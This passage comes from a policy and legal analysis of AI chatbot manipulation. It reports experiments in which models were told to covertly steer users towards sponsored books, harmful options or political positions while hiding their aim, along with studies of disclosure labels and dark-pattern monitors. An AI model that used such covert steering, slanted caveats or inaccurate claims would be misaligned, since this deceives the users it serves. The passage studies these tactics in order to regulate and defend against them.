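- **Persuasive chatbot:** the same chatbot, with instructions to steer people towards sponsored books.
- **Labelled chatbot:** the persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
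- **Covert chatbot:** the persuasive chatbot, with instructions to be subtle and hide its intent.

The table also shows the excess share relative to two baselines. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Excess share against search | Excess share against neutral chatbot | Detection score |
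|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | – | – | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 16% | – | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 63% | 56% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 60% | 52% | 35.1% |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 45% | 34% | 9.5% |

The small gap between search and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The neutral chatbot is a better baseline than search for measuring the effect of that instruction, because the two chatbots otherwise had the same interface. The researchers used models from five companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between the models.

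Under Luguri and Strahilevitz's doubling rule, the persuasive and labelled chatbots would be presumed unlawful on either baseline, but the covert one would not. It still changed the choices of about 14 in every 100 buyers, and fewer of them noticed. A company could therefore avoid the presumption by making its sales pitch weaker and better hidden.

The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since a simple 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others. Even with both a warning and a label, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label told people a book was sponsored but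 did not help them recognise the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. Some of the chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Most people did not notice any bias: 22% of those who used the persuasive chatbot and 15% of those who used the covert one reported any. People who did notice could usually name the right books.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. This is a form of endorsement test, and its advantage is that people act rather than give an opinion.

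Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. Afterwards, the share fell by about 5 percentage points for each of the three persuasive chatbots, 3.2 points for the neutral chatbot and 1.2 points for search, though the drop for search could be due to chance. For the persuasive chatbots, this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book.

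Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but indifference could also explain the results. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so many of them probably did not care much which book they got. People who don't care are easy to steer and have little to regret afterwards. The test also offered only the book or the dollar, so anyone who now wanted a different novel could not show it. And the 5-point fall is an average over the whole group, including people who had chosen an unsponsored book, so it may understate the reaction of those whom the chatbot had steered.

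The experiment covered one cheap product and one shopping session. The researchers could not deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead, but nobody knew this would happen until after data collection ended.

### Warnings about the other books

Salvi and colleagues then examined how the chatbots had promoted the books. They listed eleven tactics and had three language models check each book description for them, counting a tactic only when all three models agreed. They compared the sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation.

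The persuasive chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the rest. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to say that a sponsored book suited the user's tastes. It rarely gave demonstrably false praise. It was 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to describe one in a perfunctory way. These last two tactics were the most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book.

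An investigator who read only what the assistant wrote about the promoted product would miss this bias. She would see an enthusiastic recommendation, much like any other advertisement, and perhaps a few claims she could not verify. To find the bias, she would have to compare what the assistant says about that product with what it says about the alternatives. For the music service, this means giving equally careful attention to what the assistant says about staying and leaving.

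### More manipulative cues, but not always more influence

Counting manipulative phrases is the most obvious way to collect process evidence from a chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such counts predict influence. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

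Participants gave an initial view, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Afterwards they gave a final view and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition, investing a small bonus or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of a supplement. Participants did not know that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

Both versions of the model had a hidden goal. The "explicit steering" version had instructions to use manipulative cues, while the "non-explicit steering" version had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the experiments don't compare the model with neutral information.

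The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model checked every reply in the public policy conversations for cues, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human annotators on a separate sample. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering, even though the model in the non-explicit condition was instructed not to deceive.

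The effects on participants varied by topic:

| Topic | Model compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more views and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both versions changed more views and persuaded more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened existing views more, but reversed no more of them |
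| Health supplements | Explicit steering reversed more views, while non-explicit steering strengthened fewer views than the cards did | Explicit steering reversed more views |

The researchers counted cues only for the topic of public policy. There, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but did not detectably change more minds. Because participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, this is good evidence that counting cues is a poor way to measure influence.

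The researchers also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views, while conversations in which the model disparaged others or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These correlations are weaker evidence, because a model may appeal to guilt only when somebody is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

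It is also unclear how much of the measured influence was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investments better than cards did. If so, part of the model's effect in finance was ordinary learning. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of view, whatever the cause.

Participants in India differed from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons, while American and British participants differed from each other in 5 of 14. Indian participants, for instance, were more willing to act on public policy and health, even though the experiment strengthened their existing beliefs less often. The comparisons use raw rates, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus. Either way, a California agency should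 be careful about relying on results from another country or another kind of decision.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

A smaller experiment also found that manipulative tactics added little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after discussing them with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

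One assistant was neutral. Another secretly earned points for steering people away from the good option, and earned the most for steering them to one particular harmful option. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the emotional problems, 12.8% of decisions moved to a harmful option after a talk with the neutral assistant, compared with 42.3% for the assistant with a hidden goal and 41.5% for the one that also had the list. The excess share for the hidden goal is 70%. The paper gives two sets of figures for the financial problems. The results section reports 28.3% for the neutral assistant and 61.4% for the assistant with a hidden goal, an excess share of 54%. The abstract reports 35.8% and 62.3%, an excess share of 43%. The hidden goal more than doubles the rate in the results section but not in the abstract, so the outcome of the doubling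 rule depends on which figures are used.

The list of strategies may have made the assistant's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29% of participants who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. The experiment did not test a hidden goal without tactics, because the assistant without a list could invent its own methods, and both assistants received information about each user's personality and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities. The choices were also hypothetical, and even the neutral assistant sometimes left people worse off, which shows how hard it is to build a clean baseline.

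In an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to steer shoppers towards one of two products but forbade it to lie. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. That figure compares pushes in opposite directions, so the effect compared with a neutral assistant would probably be smaller. Most participants noticed the steering, and it still worked on them, though less strongly. The purchase was again hypothetical.

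Advice without a sales target seems to influence choices much less. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people decided. The groups had about 150 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result is consistent with that for the neutral chatbot in the bookshop. Regulators should probably start by asking for the assistant's goal, before analysing its phrasing.

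### Persuasion by volume of facts

Guilt and false urgency are recognisable, but AI models often persuade in ways that look much more respectable. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that models rely mainly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, whereas people make more use of emotion, testimonials and social pressure. The models' approach resembles rational persuasion, so counting manipulative cues would reveal little.

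The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effects are therefore points on an opinion scale, not percentages of people who changed their minds, so they do not give an excess share.

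The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points more than in the control group, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values did worse than facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is somewhat reassuring about personalised political messages, though Salvi's results suggest that tailoring may matter more in selling.

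The strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims in a conversation of perhaps ten minutes, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

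A successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why quantity matters. It compared newer models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models were more persuasive. They wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, a model made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching.

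Participants were very bad at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

These findings undermine the assumption that influence is legitimate because it contains a lot of information. A reply full of statistics can still fail as rational persuasion, because its claims may be false, irrelevant or too numerous to weigh.

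How far it fails depends on why extra claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. If the claims are true, the first two are ordinary persuasion. Relying on sheer number exploits a mental shortcut, which is part of El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation.

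Some evidence suggests that the models did more than overwhelm people with claims. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade quickly, so if the models had merely overwhelmed people, their effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Instead, after five to ten months, the models kept about 14% of their original effect and the human persuaders kept about 5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Both figures are low, and the question remains open. In the meantime, an official can check whether the claims were true, which is easier than deciding whether there were too many.

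### From opinions to petitions and money

The substantial-effect standard covers choices as well as beliefs, and what changes someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from British adults who could sign real petitions and give money to charity. The researchers told the models to persuade people without revealing that aim. Conversations with the models raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

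The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The models mostly increased signing among people who already supported the cause.

Subscribers who are mildly reluctant to leave might pay for another year because of the cancellation assistant's messages, even if their opinion of the service has not changed. An investigator who measured only opinions would miss this effect.

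The study with the debaters also tested donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to the model increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Even if the influence fades, a consumer who signed a contract because of it would still be bound by the contract.

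There is less evidence from outside experiments. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later web browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, 7.2% searched for the brand in the following week, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the conversation. The share who visited retailers' pages for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

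The excess share for searches is 60%, though nothing suggests that these recommendations were manipulative. The study was observational, so some people may have been about to search for the brand anyway. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of analysis. They did not observe purchases or disclose the number of users.

Participants in the experiments gave up a bonus, a possible prize or a free book, and none of these studies shows people spending their own savings. Many participants were also paid to sit through a conversation they might otherwise have ended. Ethical rules limit how much harm researchers can risk. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), another experiment with hidden incentives, used only non-extreme scenarios and told participants the truth afterwards. Such experiments can show a substantial effect in California's sense, but they cannot directly establish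 the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act requires.

### When process and outcome evidence disagree

Suppose the music service's assistant uses guilt in a third of its replies, but subscribers are no more likely to stay than after a plain link. Akbulut and colleagues would still call this a harm, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgement is disrespectful even when it fails. An agency relying on California's definition would probably lose a case against the service, but a European authority applying the proposed Article 10 might win.

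Now suppose the assistant uses none of the eight cues but adds a mild caveat whenever a subscriber mentions a rival service, and keeps many more subscribers as a result. The agency can show that the caveats affected people's choices, but it still has to show that they impaired people's decisions. It would need to know whether the caveats were accurate and whether the assistant applied the same scrutiny to its own plan.

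Salvi and colleagues connected the two kinds of evidence. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 20.5 percentage points higher with the open sales pitch than with the covert one. The researchers split this gap with the formula τ = τ′ + Σ aₖβₖ, where τ is the whole gap, aₖ is how much more the open version used tactic k, βₖ is the association between that tactic and a sponsored choice, and τ′ is the part the tactics do not explain. The tactics accounted for 11.8 points, or 57% of the gap. Random assignment makes the aₖ figures reliable, but not the βₖ figures, because the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each customer.

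Assigning the tactic itself at random is safer. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025 by telling one model to make facts up. The model made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Together with other results, this suggests that false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, and that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

A company could then argue that its assistant's false claims had no effect, since true ones would have worked equally well. Whether this holds depends on what the false claims are compared with. Replacing the six or seven false claims in the most persuasive conversations with true ones may hardly change the effect, but deleting them would reduce it by roughly 2 points out of 16 if each claim adds about 0.3 points. Deletion seems the fairer comparison when the company had no true claims to use instead. An investigator may not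 need to choose between the two if she can ask people what they now believe about the price or the playlists, as Willis proposed, and count those who are wrong.

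## Whether disclosure makes influence legitimate

Suppose the music service adds a line at the top of its help window: "This assistant is set up to keep you subscribed." Nothing else changes, so the assistant still holds back the half-price offer until midnight. If the subscriber complains, the company will answer that she knew what the assistant was for and made up her own mind.

That answer depends on a short argument:

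1. Influence is manipulative only if it is hidden.
2. Disclosure removes the hiddenness.
3. Disclosed influence is therefore persuasion, which people are free to accept or reject.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. Even if disclosed influence could never be manipulation, it could still be obstruction. If a company tells subscribers that they must telephone on a weekday to cancel, the requirement still makes cancelling harder. A false claim about the playlists also remains false even if the company discloses its aims.

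### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The first premise is Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence. Open guilt trips count against it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user can see what the assistant is doing. On Klenk's account, this may still be manipulation, because manipulation requires indifference to reasons but not secrecy.

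*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) defends a version of the premise, arguing that influence aimed at a vulnerability is not manipulative as long as the target is able to become conscious of that vulnerability. This is plausible for a shopper who knows that she overspends on shoes and can discount the advertisement. It is less plausible for the subscriber at midnight, because knowing that she is tired, and even that she accepts offers when she is tired, does not make her less tired.

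The premise therefore seems true only of influence that works because it is concealed. Disclosure should weaken such influence, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Four things a company can disclose

Klenk also asks what exactly has to be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message was produced. If it were the last, any AI-written message without a label would count as manipulative, including a correct answer about opening hours. The second premise has the same gap, because a company can disclose one thing and conceal another. The music service could disclose:

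- **That the speaker is an AI:** "You are chatting with an AI assistant."
- **That somebody paid:** "A headphone maker paid for this recommendation."
- **The aim:** "This assistant is set up to keep you subscribed."
- **The technique or personal data:** "We are making this offer now because you tend to accept discounts late at night."

European law on chatbots focuses on disclosing that they are AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots, requires more disclosure. Advertisers must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, explain the main criteria.

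### The AI label and the disclosure of intent

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the AI label with a fuller disclosure in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Each of the 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies, such as a flat rate of income tax, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds and rated the policy again.

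The researchers took the policies from Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, favouring those on which opinions had moved most. They also reused the most effective prompt, which told the model to argue from facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign for the policy.

Software randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

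- **No disclosure** (509 people): a plain chat window.
- **AI label** (494 people): a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which stated that the conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- **AI label plus intent** (497 people): the same card, with the added warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had orders not to mention its aim. The banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change the person's opinion.

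The chatbot received no information about which version a person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments.

| Version | Average shift towards the policy | Correctly recalled the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label plus intent | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

An experiment can find only a small gap between two groups even when a label has a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out an effect large enough to matter. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. After adjusting for people's starting views and for the policy, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This interval lies entirely within the limits, so any effect of the label on persuasion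 was small. The label's effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it also passed equivalence tests.

The likely reason is that people already knew what the label disclosed. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Disclosing the intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval: 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign. They were not significantly angrier, and they didn't leave sooner.

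So roughly half of the chatbot's influence depended on people not having this information. The card disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim together, so it is hard to tell which part mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would put most people on their guard, and a card for an assistant without such orders might have less effect.

The reduction also may not be entirely a gain, because some people may have dismissed sound arguments when they distrusted the source. The remaining 6.3 points are the experiment's best candidate for legitimate persuasion, provided that the chatbot's facts were true.

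Other research on AI labels fits this explanation fairly well. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested written messages and reported their finding in the title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. But in the experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Someone scrolling past an image may not realize that a model made it, and its origin matters a good deal if the image is supposed to prove that something happened.

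### Warnings about payment, bias and targeting

Labels that disclose payment have had little effect in conversation so far. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce how often people chose the promoted books.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested the effect of telling people about a persuasion technique. In three studies, 666, 432 and 669 participants rated real political advertisements from Facebook, some of which suited their score on openness to experience, a personality trait. A pop-up on half of these warned that the text seemed to be in a style tailored to appeal to them and was probably a result of "psychological microtargeting".

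The tailored advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. The pop-up lowered their scores by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, which the researchers' equivalence tests classed as negligible. But those tests were lenient, because they treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and an effect of that size would have removed more than half of the advantage of tailoring. In the third study, the pop-up removed about a third of it. The pop-up clearly did not solve the problem, but it is too strong to say that it had no effect.

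Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. A message such as "we chose this for you because of your history" could easily work as a recommendation, and companies already use such wording to sell things.

A general warning of bias has done no better. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which an AI assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions while participants wrote about a social issue. Their views moved in the direction of the slant, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Participants had typed or accepted the slanted sentences themselves, which may have made the ideas harder to disown.

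Theory also gives reason to doubt that disclosing a technique always benefits consumers. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that earns more from one of two products and decides which one a customer sees first. If customers do not understand the ranking algorithm, the platform puts the more profitable product first. If they do understand it, they can infer something about how well a product suits them from its position, and the platform can design the ranking to exploit that inference. In the model, transparency helps customers when the algorithm discourages them from searching further, but harms some or all of them when it encourages more searching. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that customers can understand a system correctly and still end up worse off.

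### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

The argument for disclosure also assumes that people who recognise an influence can resist it. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, shoppers who correctly identified that the assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from other fields. In five studies with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but they became better at telling true content from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

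AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model detects one of five dark patterns, such as flattery or bias towards a brand. In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot used a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies, and after each of these the participant could follow or decline its suggestion. One suggestion was a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than a nearby alternative.

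| Group (30 people each) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference to which hotel people chose. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings. Yet people given these warnings were no more likely to flag manipulative messages, and they reported no greater awareness of dark patterns afterwards. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, although a flag button was always available.

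The groups were too small to show that the written reply made the warning worse or that briefings are useless. The choices were also hypothetical. The percentages cover only the manipulative suggestions, so they do not show whether the barking also made people turn down good advice.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed disclosure. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone with a question about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a tag to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive.

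With these disclosures, beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points they moved without them. People's intention to act on the advice also fell, by 0.52 standard deviations, but their trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell further, by 0.84. Even when they could see the tags, people showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

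This is the strongest evidence that disclosing a technique can work, but the labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which an independent monitor would not have. Smith and colleagues first asked a language model to label the replies, but its labels matched those of two human readers little better than chance, and the two readers agreed only moderately with each other. The final version could use the chatbot's plan because the researchers had instructed it to pick a tactic before it wrote. AI Watchdog's detector worked without such a plan, but it was detecting patterns that researchers had scripted.

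Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that monitoring software that comments on another system's messages is a second layer of persuasion, and that it could learn which users are easiest to steer. They want independent audits of the monitor and want it to run on the user's device.

### Who has to do the work

This kind of protection takes effort. According to the researchers' figures, the group with dismissable warnings saw about 13 alerts in 28 replies, about four of them on replies with no scripted dark pattern. Few people would put up with that every day, and those who did would probably stop reading the alerts. Smith and colleagues also worry about a "protective honeypot," in which a warning system may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

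Domínguez de Olazábal makes the same criticism of the off switches in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, comparing them to cookie banners. Consent to cookies began as a sound legal protection, but companies made the process difficult to navigate, and the public's irritation then became an argument for weakening the law. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, so it is a poor guide to public opinion, but it weakens the claim that consumers want these features on by default.

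One objection to banning disclosed influence is that a ban would treat adults as unable to judge for themselves. Someone who reads that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion, decides to hear it out and then agrees has done nothing that needs correcting. A ban would also cover a charity's fundraising assistant or a health department's chatbot that openly argues for vaccination. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments may have good reasons to use persuasive chatbots, and that disclosure already loses the sponsor some goodwill.

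This reply is convincing for open argument but much weaker for influence that gives people nothing to judge, such as an obstacle or an offer timed to reach them when they are exhausted. It also doesn't apply to an opt-in, because every adult who wants the feature can still have it. The practical dispute is often about who has to find the setting, and that would take the company less effort than it would take millions of users.

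### Disclosures that help a person decide

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that transparency matters as a means of supporting people's autonomy, and that other goods can sometimes outweigh it. If that is right, a disclosure should be judged by what a person can do with it.

By that test, an AI label adds little in an ordinary chat window. It matters more where people could mistake the source, as with a realistic image or perhaps a voice on the telephone. A payment label gives people a reason to discount a recommendation, but the bookshop result suggests that many won't do so unless they also learn how the payment affects what the assistant tells them about the alternatives.

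The case that disclosure supports autonomy is stronger when the aim is disclosed, because people then know which conclusion to be careful about. But the disclosure has to be true, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. The line in the music service's help window would meet this test if it were accurate and the subscriber saw it before she began.

Disclosing a technique or the use of personal data is useful when the disclosure is specific and comes in time to act on. "We personalise your experience" meets neither condition. An honest disclosure might be "We held this offer back until midnight because you accept offers when you are tired", but companies are unlikely to write that. Even if one did, the subscriber would need a way to act on the information, and the simplest would be for the offer to stay open until noon the next day.

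## Vulnerable users and emotional dependence

Consumer law has mainly treated vulnerability as a lasting trait of a minority, such as youth or disability. But vulnerability can also be a temporary state, such as grief, fatigue or loneliness, that affects anyone for an evening or a year. Most consumer law would not count a subscriber as vulnerable for being tired at midnight.

For a fixed interface, it is more practical to define vulnerability by lasting traits, such as age, than by temporary states, such as grief. A shop that shows everyone the same page can foresee that children will visit, but not which visitors lost a parent last month. An adaptive system can often detect such states from what people write, what they listen to and when they are awake. It can also help create them. For example, an AI companion can contribute to a user's tiredness by keeping him talking until two in the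 morning, then offer him a subscription while he is tired.

### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

Under EU consumer law, the test for most selling practices is their effect on an "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In *Compass Banca*, an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this consumer should be assumed to be less rational, given research on cognitive biases.

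*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a dispute over an Italian bank that had customers sign loan and insurance contracts at the same time. The insurance was optional and partly covered risks unrelated to the loan, but many customers thought the two came as a package. The Italian competition authority objected to the way the bank framed the offer and wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. It noted that people who ask for loans typically need money quickly, which is a state rather than a trait, and fined the bank €4.7 million.

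The Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that the average consumer can have cognitive biases. But to find a practice unfair, an authority must have "duly established" that it materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation"; the risk of a bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious update with a rather high threshold. They note that the court did not consider whether vulnerability is a universal condition, as some scholars argue it is in digital markets.

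The ruling gives an authority some help with the midnight offer. "Particular circumstances" could include the hour, so the authority could ask how an average consumer behaves when exhausted. It would still need evidence about these subscribers, since a general study of fatigue would show only a risk. The company could reply that most people ignore midnight offers, because the court repeated that a practice is not unfair if it distorts only the behaviour of people less circumspect than average. That reply is strongest when a system selects the few people on whom an offer works.

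### What a company must know about its customers

Before the Commission published its Digital Fairness Act, the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that the law explicitly treat exploiting "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care that EU law expects of traders. This would have emphasized what the trader does with a weakness rather than who the customer is.

Article 5(3) of the Commission's proposal still describes kinds of consumer, but more broadly than the current directive does. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it replaces "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" with disability, age, credulity, or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair judgement. The new wording would probably cover a recent bereavement but not ordinary tiredness.

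Two other articles apply to particular uses of personal data:

- Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data, such as data about health or religion.
- Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

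Suppose the music service's software identifies 1,000 subscribers who each have a 60% chance of being recently bereaved, and the service raises their renewal price because grieving people seldom compare prices. The company can be almost sure that several hundred of them are bereaved, but it can't be reasonably certain about any one of them. An optimising system may have no category for bereavement and may only have found that people with a certain listening history accept higher prices. The company would then know even less about who is bereaved.

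Neither article requires a trader to process more personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This is reasonable, since few customers want a music service to investigate whether they are grieving. But the rule also rewards companies for not looking closely at what their software has learned. A fairer test might hold a company to the predictions it acts on. For example, a company that charges a customer more because its software predicts a 60% chance that they are vulnerable should also have to give them the protection.

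The Blog also notes that Article 12 omits a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. An advertiser could therefore target lonely adults without breaching Article 12, provided it did not use specially protected data. To act against this, an authority would have to rely on the Act's general prohibitions.

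### Replies to a goodbye

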